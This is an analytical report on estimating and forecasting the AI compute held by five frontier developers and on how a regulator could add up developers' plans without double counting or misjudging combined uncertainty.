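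Epoch AI then has to estimate which chips use the power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a short delay for installation. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of server and network equipment, so a megawatt runs roughly 690 of them. A GB200, one of the newer Blackwell chips, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt runs about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would therefore run 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100, and 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the actual mix came to about 1.7 million H100e. Its September model gives 1.74 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

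Epoch AI checks this against OpenAI's cloud bill, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because OpenAI was growing so quickly, it was paying far more per month in December than in January, so Epoch AI first estimates the annual rate of spending at the end of the year. It can then divide by the price of an hour's use:

**H100e = annual spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)**

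The spending method gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, very close to the figure from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. The two methods use different data, so their agreement for 2025 supports the estimate. But both probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and comparing the two methods would not reveal that omission.

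Spending is the weaker evidence of the two because prices vary widely. Epoch AI assumes about $1.95 per H100e-hour for Anthropic in 2024 and $1.34 for Meta's long contracts in 2025. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips (about 280,000 H100e), or $4.50 per H100e-hour. That is roughly twice the going rate for short rentals, according to Patel in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*. A regulator that converted Google's payments at Meta's price would estimate more than three times as many chips as Google had rented.

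Spending plans can still help forecast a developer's compute. In testimony cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion. Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, puts the cost of renting a gigawatt of compute at $10 to $13 billion a year, so OpenAI's budget would pay for an average of 3.8 to 5 gigawatts over the year. The lower figure is consistent with some outside analysts' expectation that OpenAI would grow from 1.9 gigawatts to 5 or 6 by December. If OpenAI filled all the new capacity with GB200s, it would end 2026 with about 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e.

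### Anthropic and xAI: known sites

Anthropic has published no such capacity figure. The best estimate for the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Because OpenAI had an interest in understating Anthropic's capacity, Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The estimate also fits poorly with reported spending. It is 74 percent of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025, $6.8 billion, was 42 percent of OpenAI's. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or because it paid less for it, since about half was probably Amazon's cheaper Trainium2 chips.

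Anthropic's known sites give a minimum for its compute. Amazon built its Project Rainier campus in Indiana for Anthropic, and Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. An Amazon site in Mississippi probably adds 200,000 H100e. Anthropic also rents Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere, so Epoch AI's total of 1.19 million H100e is plausible.

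The estimate for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX now owns and calls SpaceXAI, comes almost entirely from its data centre sites. Colossus 1 in Memphis had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 Blackwell chips, or about 276,000 H100e. The first part of Colossus 2 brought the total to 554,000 H100e. xAI's range is the narrowest of the five developers because the main doubt is only whether some of the next 110,000 chips were already running on 31 December.

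### Google DeepMind and Meta: guessing the laboratory's share

Google and Meta own most of the chips they use, and Epoch AI can estimate each company's total fairly well from chip sales. But each company's frontier lab shares the chips with other parts of the business, and neither company discloses how it divides them.

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025 and was running 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute goes to the cloud business. That half includes both chips that Google rents to other companies and chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half, or 46 percent overall, which is about 1.58 million of the H100e that Google was running. It considers any overall share from a third to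 two-thirds plausible. That uncertainty alone means DeepMind's compute could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.3 million H100e.

Meta also uses its chips to run the software that chooses which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta was running 1.72 million H100e and that Meta Superintelligence Labs, its frontier division, used about half of that, plus a small amount of rented compute. The evidence for the division's share includes an analyst firm's model and offhand remarks on a podcast, and Epoch AI calls the estimate "pretty rough". A regulator with the power to demand information could replace the estimates for both companies by asking them how they allocate their chips.

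| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90 percent range, end of 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's power estimate, known sites |
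| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| xAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Known sites |

### Which chips count as the developer's

Including the Microsoft chips that run OpenAI's models could add roughly 25 percent to OpenAI's total, from 1.74 million H100e to almost 2.2 million. There are good reasons to leave them out. OpenAI cannot reassign these chips to research, and since renegotiating its agreement with Microsoft in April 2026 it no longer receives a share of the revenue they earn. But a regulator that wants to know how widely OpenAI's models are used would have to include them.

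Anthropic's models also run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, but unlike OpenAI, Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue as its own. Epoch AI follows each company's accounts, so its figure for Anthropic includes these chips, which make up about 10 percent of the total, while its figure for OpenAI excludes the equivalent chips. This is sensible for a researcher with limited data, but if a regulator did the same, a developer could reduce its official compute by rewriting a contract. It would be safer to assign each chip to the company that can decide what runs on it, and to apply that rule to everyone.

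Chip ownership is also changing. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* describes how Anthropic has begun to obtain chips from suppliers such as Broadcom and install them in data centres it rents. A count based on who owns or leases the chips would show Anthropic's compute jumping, even if the company had only replaced chips it used to rent from a cloud company.

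### What contracts and filings add

Contracts are the best evidence of a developer's compute over the next year or two, because developers buy capacity long before they use it. Anthropic attributes its 2026 results partly to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its IPO prospectus, public since 26 October 2026, describes nine large compute deals and gives the terms of each and the dates of most.

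Anthropic redacted the total, and outside estimates differ widely. Tom's Hardware puts the nine deals at between $782 billion and $807 billion. A month earlier, Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* had reported at least $518 billion, based on a confidential draft. It said Anthropic could not cancel about 80 percent of that amount, or would owe it whether or not it used the compute. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against comparing such totals, because some combine fixed commitments with spending that may never happen.

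The prospectus doesn't give capacity in gigawatts either, and a regulator can't work it out from the dollar amounts. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* cites a count by the technology publication The Information of deals for 14.8 gigawatts at $517 billion, or about $35 million per megawatt. But two of the deals, with the cloud companies Lambda and Nscale, cost about $100 million per megawatt, based on the figures in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*. The contracts run for different periods, and some cover only equipment while others cover a complete cloud service, so the regulator has to read each one.

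The regulator also has to read the exit terms in a developer's contracts. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 even if it uses less compute than that amount would buy, but it pays Nscale only as Nscale delivers. A contract shows what a developer has agreed to pay for, but the supplier can still deliver late. Anthropic can also end up with more compute than its long-term contracts provide, because it buys short-term capacity at higher prices when demand exceeds supply.

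Announced partnerships are weaker evidence than contracts. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans* lists OpenAI's 2025 alliances as 10 gigawatts each with Nvidia and Broadcom, up to 6 with AMD and 4.5 with Oracle. The total of up to 30.5 gigawatts could count the same gigawatt twice, because Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD supply chips while Oracle supplies data centres to put them in.

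Securities filings are more reliable than announcements, because a company that misleads its investors can face legal penalties. But companies write them for investors, who care more about money than chips. Nvidia's annual report refers to one large customer only as "one AI research and deployment company", which is almost certainly OpenAI. SpaceX does report gigawatts (1.7 on 30 September 2026), but that figure covers everything it has built, including the data centres it rents to xAI's competitors.

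### Plans and outcomes

OpenAI's spending plans have changed repeatedly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments. In February 2026 the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, according to Ekonomist's *OpenAI'dan 800 milyar dolarlık revizyon*. By July the figure was $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). The highest figure is 2.3 times the lowest. In November OpenAI was discussing a revision of its capacity for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

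The company's plans in gigawatts look steadier, but they come from a memo meant to impress. Bloomberg obtained the memo in April 2026, and Tangermann describes it in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. In it, OpenAI planned for 30 gigawatts by 2030 and expected Anthropic to have only 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. Growing from 1.9 gigawatts to 30 in five years requires growth of about 74 percent a year, much less than the tripling OpenAI achieved in both 2024 and 2025, so the plan is believable on the company's own record. The estimate for Anthropic may already be too low, since The Information's count of 14.8 gigawatts is about twice as high. But those deliveries extend over several years, and Anthropic could still end 2027 with 8 gigawatts running.

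A regulator also has to check what a developer means by capacity. In April OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States, which it had originally planned to reach by 2029. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI had contracted 3 of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days. Four months earlier the company had 1.9 gigawatts in total, so most of the 10 gigawatts must have been contracts for future capacity.

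Many planned sites open late or not at all. Tangermann, citing Bloomberg and the journalist Ed Zitron, reports that companies delayed or cancelled roughly half of the data centres due to open in the United States, because of rising costs and shortages of electrical equipment. This figure doesn't justify halving every developer's plan, because it covers data centres in general and counts a short delay the same as a cancellation.

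A cancelled site may not reduce the developer's total. OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 gigawatts to about 2, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. An OpenAI executive said the company would put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Meta was reportedly considering leasing the space. If both happened, OpenAI's forecast would stay the same and Meta's would rise. OpenAI also paused a British project and abandoned one in Norway. Nvidia agreed in August to back a 4.25-gigawatt first phase of OpenAI's planned 8-gigawatt campus in Ohio, according to Lilly (2026), *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*.

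Short-term plans for buying chips may be more reliable. In January 2024 Meta said it would have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of the year. Meta never confirmed that it met this target, according to Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's own estimate of Meta's Nvidia chips at that date is also about 600,000 H100 equivalents. This is only one case, and the plan covered a single year.

Longer plans depend on revenue that the developer has yet to earn. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* quotes an extreme example from Amodei. If he ordered $1 trillion of compute for the end of 2027 and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. A regulator that asks for a developer's compute plan should therefore also ask for the revenue forecast behind it, and for how much compute the developer would buy if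 revenue fell short.

### One contract can change the forecast

A transfer of chips between companies can change a single developer's compute by more than a year of steady growth would, even though the sector's total stays the same. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. Colossus 1 equalled almost a quarter of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, and more than 40 percent of xAI's. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), xAI was struggling so badly that it could not use the site. A forecast that extended each company's past growth would have counted those chips as xAI's instead of Anthropic's.

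The agreement has since become much larger. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which was expected in December 2026. By comparison, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on all its compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The initial terms end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel with 90 days' notice.

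Musk has said that Anthropic is extremely likely to stay and will probably want another 10 gigawatts, but IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* points out that Anthropic has announced no such order. A forecast of Anthropic's compute for the summer of 2027 should therefore have separate versions with and without the SpaceX chips, since an average of the two would describe a situation that nobody expects.

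Even a correct total doesn't show how much compute a developer will use for training. Anthropic manages its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't publish how it divides them. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took at most 44 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 percent a year later. By contrast, the share OpenAI spends on running models seems to have risen. Patel puts it at about a quarter in 2024 and probably half or more now.

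A developer can move chips between research and serving customers within weeks, because it doesn't have to build anything. When Anthropic gained access to SpaceX's chips, it immediately doubled some usage limits for its programming tool, Claude Code. It could also tighten limits to free chips for a training run. To forecast the largest run a developer could attempt, the regulator should start from all the chips the developer controls, not only those it currently uses for research.

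### Who could start a large run, and when

A sector forecast can show that the world has enough chips for a training run of a given size, but not which companies could start one. Few companies could, because frontier training systems are so expensive. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025) counts only five companies that had enough compute for frontier training and were trying to build human-level AI, the same five as in the table. It estimates that a frontier training system cost $5 to $7 billion in 2024 and $7 to $11 billion in 2025.

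A regulator may want to know who could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the level above which two of the proposed international agreements would ban training. At 40 percent utilisation, a 90-day run of that size takes about 320,000 H100e. If a developer can spare half its chips for one run, it needs about 640,000 in total. On Epoch AI's middle estimates, none of the five had that many at the end of 2024. By the end of 2025, four did and xAI was just short.

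The regulator can also estimate when each developer had enough chips for such a run. If each developer's compute grew at a steady rate through 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI passed 640,000 H100e around the start of May, Anthropic in late August and Meta in early September. Meta's date is the least certain, since at the low end of its range it had still not reached that level by the end of the year. Having enough chips doesn't show that a developer planned such a run, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth of that compute.

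The same calculation shows why the regulator has to update its list whenever a different developer takes over a large site. Colossus 1 alone could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 105 days. When Anthropic rented it from xAI, Anthropic gained a site large enough for such a run and xAI lost one, while the world's stock of chips stayed the same.

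## Why believable plans can add up to an impossible total

When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX, a regulator with a forecast for each developer had to add the site to Anthropic's total and subtract it from xAI's. If it had forgotten to subtract it, its sector forecast would have counted the site's 276,000 H100e twice, even though each company's forecast would still have looked reasonable on its own.

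"Aggregation paradox" is an informal label for totals like this, not a theorem, and has no settled source. It covers two problems that need different responses. In the physical version, the plans add up to more than chipmakers, builders and power companies can deliver. Some plans will then fail whatever the regulator does, and the regulator has to work out whose. In the legal version, companies could build everything they plan, but the total would exceed the sector cap, so only enforcement can prevent it. Both can happen at once. If plans total 14 million H100e, the industry can supply 13 million and the cap is 12 million, then supply limits will stop one million of the planned H100e from being built, and enforcement has to stop another million.

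The physical limit on supply is much less certain than the legal cap, because it has to be forecast and because large orders can raise it by giving chipmakers a reason to expand. If plans add up to slightly more than the forecast supply, the error may be in the forecast rather than the plans.

### What developer limits can guarantee

Developer limits guarantee a sector cap only if the limits themselves add up to no more than the cap:

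**limit 1 + limit 2 + … + limit n ≤ sector cap**

Companies that file no plan also need room under the cap. Five limits of 2 million H100e each add up to 10 million, which fits under a cap of 12 million but leaves only 2 million for everyone else in the world.

A sector total under the cap also doesn't guarantee that every developer is within its own limit. Suppose that five developers have 4, 2, 2, 2 and 1 million H100e. Their total of 11 million is under the cap, but the largest developer is a third over its limit of 3 million. A regulator that measured only the sector's total, for example from chip sales, would miss this.

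Limits on growth are easier to add up than limits on size. If no developer may grow by more than 20 percent in a year, the existing developers' total can't grow by more than 20 percent either, because its growth is a weighted average of theirs. This doesn't work for a new company that starts with nothing, because any percentage of zero is zero. The regulator has to either ban it from having chips or give it an allowance on top of everyone else's.

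### Rivals count on the same supply

Developers make their plans separately, but they buy from the same few chipmakers and cloud companies. Epoch AI illustrates where this leads with two developers that together have 20 percent of the world's AI compute. Their compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's triples, as it did in 2025. Their share therefore grows by a third each year:

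**share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ**

The table applies these rates to the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the end of 2025.

| Years | Two developers (million H100e) | World (million H100e) | Their share | Left for everyone else (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 16 | 20% | 12.8 |
| 1 | 12.8 | 48 | 27% | 35 |
| 2 | 51 | 144 | 36% | 93 |
| 3 | 205 | 432 | 47% | 227 |
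| 4 | 819 | 1,296 | 63% | 477 |
| 5 | 3,277 | 3,888 | 84% | 611 |
| 6 | 13,107 | 11,664 | 112% | −1,443 |

The two developers together pass 100 percent after 5.6 years. The arithmetic is correct and both growth rates come from recent experience, but the rates can't both continue.

The last column gives an earlier warning than the two developers' share does. Everyone else's compute multiplies by 2.75 in the first year but by only 1.28 in the fifth. Long before the total becomes impossible, the plans work only if all other users of AI chips, including Google's and Meta's advertising systems, almost stop expanding. A regulator can ask whether that is likely while the two developers' share is still 50 or 60 percent.

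Epoch AI calls the illustration naive and expects the leading developers instead to slow down, take over most of the industry's compute, or both. If they kept quadrupling after using up the spare supply, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. OpenAI already plans slower growth. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of power capacity in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, after tripling in each of the previous two years.

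The date when the two developers' combined share would pass 100 percent also depends heavily on how fast the world's compute grows. At the 2.6-fold growth of the year to mid-2026, it would happen after 3.7 years. More recent spending figures suggest a later date. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 118 percent more than a year earlier. If spending kept growing at that rate and each dollar still bought 49 percent more computing power every year, new compute would grow 3.2-fold a year. If the world's total kept pace, the two developers would take almost eight years to pass 100 percent. The illustration is therefore useful for finding which plans conflict, but not for predicting when they will.

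The two largest buyers' near-term plans do fit together. Some outside analysts expect Anthropic, like OpenAI, to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If both fill their new capacity with GB200s, they will have roughly 11 to 13 million H100e between them. The sales trend implies that 33 to 42 million will be running in total, so their share would be between a quarter and two-fifths, at or above the 27 percent in the table.

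Companies are already competing for this supply. The hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, in March to free computing power for more profitable uses, and that GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to its programming assistant in April. A plan to expand either service would have been believable a few months earlier.

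### The same chip in two plans

One company often owns a chip that another uses, and both can include it in their plans. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud and technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's.

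Suppose a regulator adds the compute of the five owners to that of the five frontier developers. The owners have 71 percent of the world's 20.2 million H100e, or 14.3 million. The developers use about 6.15 million, by the middle estimates for the end of 2025. The sum is 20.5 million, slightly more than the world total, because it counts nearly all the compute of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory twice. This double counting adds up to 5.5 million H100e. Only xAI's chips, which SpaceX owns, should be added to the owners' total.

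Some chips could even be counted three times. Microsoft rents some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI, so the owner, Microsoft and the customer might each report it. Joint ventures can also lead to repeated counting, since a technology company may share ownership of a data centre with the site's developer or with outside investors.

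SpaceX's Memphis sites held about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. If SpaceX filed a plan for all of them, Anthropic filed one for the 276,000 at Colossus 1, and Google filed one for the roughly 280,000 it has rented since October, the three plans would count about 556,000 H100e twice. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, which makes it both a landlord and a tenant, so a rule that removed all tenants or all landlords from the list would leave out some of Google's compute.

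Applying one rule to every company again solves the problem. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investment firm's collection of charts, assigns chips to whoever owns or operates them and doesn't count them again for tenants. Epoch AI assigns them to the user, so its figure for Google DeepMind leaves out the chips that Google rents to Anthropic. Either rule prevents double counting, unless the regulator takes some companies' figures from a list of owners and others' from a list of users.

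The rule also needs a date. If the regulator asks every developer for its highest compute during 2026, both xAI and Anthropic can truthfully include Colossus 1. The regulator should instead ask every developer for its compute on the same date, and repeat the question often enough to catch transfers.

### Upper estimates do not add up

A regulator may ask each developer for a cautious upper estimate instead of a single figure. This is usually the 90th percentile, a level the developer expects to stay below nine times out of ten. Adding these estimates together almost always gives too high a figure for the sector's own cautious upper estimate.

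Suppose five developers each expect 2 million H100e, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of outcomes from the average) of 0.6 million. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the average, or about 2.77 million for each developer. The five upper estimates add up to 13.8 million. The sector would reach that total only if all five developers did unusually well in the same year, or if some did far better still.

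The correct upper estimate depends on whether the developers' errors go together. Correlation measures this on a scale where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall in step. The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, is:

**variance of the total = sum of all the variances + 2 × the sum, over every pair of developers, of (correlation × one standard deviation × the other)**

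Each developer's variance is 0.6², or 0.36, so the five variances add up to 1.8. If the errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of 1.8, or 1.34 million. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the ten pairs add another 3.6 to the variance, and the standard deviation rises to 2.32 million. The average total is 10 million in both cases.

| Correlation between errors | 90th percentile of the total (million H100e) | Chance of exceeding a cap of 12 million | Chance of exceeding 13.8 million |
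|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.7 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 19% | 5% |
| 1 | 13.8 | 25% | 10% |

Adding the developers' upper estimates gives the right upper estimate for the sector only if their errors are perfectly correlated. If the errors are unrelated, the total has about a one in 500 chance of reaching that sum. Assuming that they are unrelated is also risky, because at a correlation of 0.5 the chance of exceeding the cap is almost three times as high.

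Readers can make the same mistake with published estimates. The upper ends of Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges for the five frontier developers add up to about 8.9 million H100e, while the middle estimates add up to 6.15 million. If the errors were independent, the upper end of the range for their total would be closer to 7.5 million. But they probably aren't, because the estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all rely on an assumption about how long buyers take to install chips, and the estimate for Anthropic comes from an OpenAI memo. Epoch AI also warns that the uncertainty in its ownership figures may be correlated.

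Adding up each developer's most likely outcome doesn't give the most likely total either. Suppose that each of five developers has a 70 percent chance of opening its new site on time, which would give it 2.8 million H100e, and a 30 percent chance of a delay that leaves it with 2 million. Each plan will probably succeed, but if the delays are unrelated, the chance that all five succeed is only 17 percent. The average total is 12.8 million H100e, compared with 14 million if every site opens on time. A regulator that wants to add forecasts should therefore ask for averages, because the average of a total equals the sum of the averages, whether or not the outcomes are correlated.

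Experienced estimators often get this wrong. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022) call the mistake the summation fallacy and report four studies of it in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*. In two of them, professionals with experience in estimation predicted total project times that were inconsistent with their own estimates for the individual tasks. A third study traced the inconsistency to the way people added the estimates, which produced totals that were too high in some cases and too low in others, and ranges that were far too wide. The fourth suggests that people make the same mistake with other uncertain quantities.

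Companies make this mistake in paid work too. Jørgensen, in *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates*, paid 44 software companies to estimate projects and examined their methods. Thirty-two added single figures that were undefined or were not averages. Six gave ranges, and four of them added all the minimums and all the maximums. Only two calculated averages before adding. These were small and medium-sized companies that he found through an internet search, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

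Adding the upper ends of developers' ranges makes the sector's range too wide, but the individual ranges may be much too narrow to begin with. Jørgensen cites an earlier study in which software professionals gave ranges that they were 90 percent sure, or almost sure, would contain the true figure, and only about 30 percent did. The two errors could roughly cancel, so a regulator that corrected only the addition could end up with a worse upper estimate than before. It therefore also needs to compare developers' past ranges with what happened.

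### Who gains from a wrong plan

Random errors partly cancel when the regulator adds the plans, but deliberate ones usually don't, because developers that face the same rule have the same reason to misreport. Suppose the cap is 12 million H100e and five developers each expect to have 2.4 million, which puts the sector exactly at the cap. If all of them overstate by 15 percent, the plans total 13.8 million, and the sector appears to be 1.8 million over the cap. If all understate by 15 percent, the plans total 10.2 million, and the sector appears to be 1.8 million under it.

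Developers have good reasons to overstate their plans to investors, suppliers and rivals. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* notes that OpenAI sent investors its memo about future compute just after Anthropic presented a new model, Claude Mythos. Anthropic responded that its latest deal with Google and Broadcom was its largest compute commitment so far. Both companies were promoting themselves rather than reporting to a regulator, so a regulator that added up such statements could get too high a total.

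A shortage can inflate orders as well as announcements. Epoch AI points out that customers may temporarily buy more chips than they can install to secure future supply. That can't continue for long, because idle chips are expensive, but a forecast made during the shortage would count the extra chips as compute that will be running. Grid operators have had the same problem with data centres that request more electricity than they will use. A sector cap could make the problem worse if the regulator gave larger allowances to developers with larger plans.

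Much of the exaggeration comes from statements that are true. Data centres usually open in stages over months or years, and companies rarely make that clear, according to Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (2025). For example, Anthropic's April 2026 agreement with Amazon was for up to 5 gigawatts, but less than a fifth of that was due by the end of the year. A regulator that entered 5 gigawatts in its forecast for December would overstate the capacity due by more than 4 gigawatts.

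The incentive reverses when a report brings duties or counts against a limit. A developer just over 3 million H100e would gain by leaving out a short rental, calling a site unfinished, or treating shared chips as its cloud supplier's. The supplier would have as much reason to assign them to the developer, so neither might report them. This is an inference from the incentives, not from a documented case, and fear of penalties may keep most developers honest. But because the incentive can run either way, the regulator can't correct every plan by the same percentage. It has to know whom the developer wrote the plan for and what it expected to gain.

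### Known developers are not the whole sector

The sum of the plans can also be far too low. The five best-equipped frontier developers had 6.15 million H100e, which was about 38 percent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025 if chips took one quarter to install, and about half if they took two. A regulator that forecast these five developers perfectly would still have missed 6 to 10 million H100e.

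Most lists of developers begin with the companies that researchers know best. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (Epoch AI, 2026) covers only five American developers so far, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the leading Chinese laboratories belong in the project. Microsoft and Amazon also build large models of their own, and Epoch AI thinks their internal laboratories may have a lot of compute. Lists of sites are also incomplete. The 13 large American data centres that Epoch AI was tracking in November 2025 held about 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 15 percent of the chips delivered by then.

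New developers can appear within a single forecast period. In 2026 the start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute. At the price Google pays SpaceX, that sum would rent about 46,000 H100e, more than twice the size of the cluster in the 90-day training run example. Few regulators would have had Reflection AI on their lists a year earlier. Companies also disappear from the list, as when SpaceX bought the programming company Cursor, whose team now develops models with xAI's.

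The regulator can't reliably fix the gap by forecasting the five developers' compute and multiplying by a fixed ratio. At the end of 2025, the world had about 2.6 times as much running compute as the five, but that ratio falls whenever they grow faster than the rest. If their compute quadruples in a year and the world's triples, the ratio at the end of the year is just under 2, and multiplying by 2.6 gives a world total of 64 million H100e instead of 48 million.

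Missing developers can also hide double counting. The sum of owners and users above came to 20.5 million H100e, within 2 percent of the true total of 20.2 million. But it counted up to 5.5 million H100e twice and left out at least 5 million that belonged to Chinese companies, smaller cloud companies and others. A match between the bottom-up and top-down totals is therefore good evidence that a regulator's lists are nearly complete only if the regulator has also checked which chips were counted.

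### When the total is easier to forecast than its parts

Totals are often easier to forecast than their parts because the errors in the parts cancel. Electricity use is the best-studied example. *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting* (Sevlian and Rajagopal, 2014) used a year of records from more than 180,000 customers of a Californian utility. It formed random groups of between one and 100,000 homes and forecast each group's use an hour ahead. Forecasts for single homes in earlier research were typically wrong by up to 30 percent, while forecasts for whole power systems were wrong by only 1 or 2 percent.

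They found that the improvement stops at a certain size. In its simplest form, their formula is:

**relative error = √(a ÷ W + b)**

*W* is the group's average electricity use, *a* measures the errors particular to each customer, and *b* measures the error that remains however large the group is. As *W* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the error settles at the square root of *b*. With one forecasting method, the error levelled off at about 2,000 average homes, where the lowest possible error was about 2 percent. Adding tens of thousands more homes hardly reduced it.

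Forecast errors cancel out less for AI compute than for household electricity, because a handful of developers use a large part of the compute and the same events affect all of them. In the example with five developers, each forecast has a standard deviation of 30 percent of its average. For the total, the standard deviation is 13 percent of the average if the errors are unrelated and 23 percent if their correlation is 0.5. With 100 such developers, it would fall to 3 percent if the errors were unrelated, but only to 21 percent at a correlation of 0.5.

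Competition between developers can make the total much easier to forecast. If the supply of chips is fixed, one developer can gain chips only if another loses them, so the forecast errors for different developers are negatively correlated. With five equal developers, a correlation of −0.25 between every pair makes the variance of the total zero. For example, the regulator might not know whether Anthropic or xAI would use Colossus 1 but still know how many chips were there.

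Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas measured this effect in human forecasters in *The Sum and Its Parts*. They asked students to study 80 periods of demand for two products and then predict the next 30. Some students predicted total demand directly. Others predicted demand for one or both products, and the researchers added those forecasts together. When demand for the products moved in opposite directions, the direct forecasts had an average error of 19 units, compared with 39 to 59 for the sums. The direct forecasts were slightly worse when demand moved together, with an average error of 124 compared with 112 to 120, and also when the products were unrelated. An ideal statistical method would have done equally well both ways, so the differences came from human judgement, which a regulator relies on when it has only a few years of data.

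Mathematical results support forecasting the total first, but under narrower conditions. *Dirichlet Proportions Model for Hierarchically Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting* (2022) proves that, in a simplified setting, forecasting the parts separately can multiply the avoidable error by up to the number of parts, compared with forecasting the total and dividing it according to each part's expected share. Dividing a total this way suits a sector where shares are fairly predictable. AI developers' shares may not be, because a single contract can move a quarter of a developer's compute.

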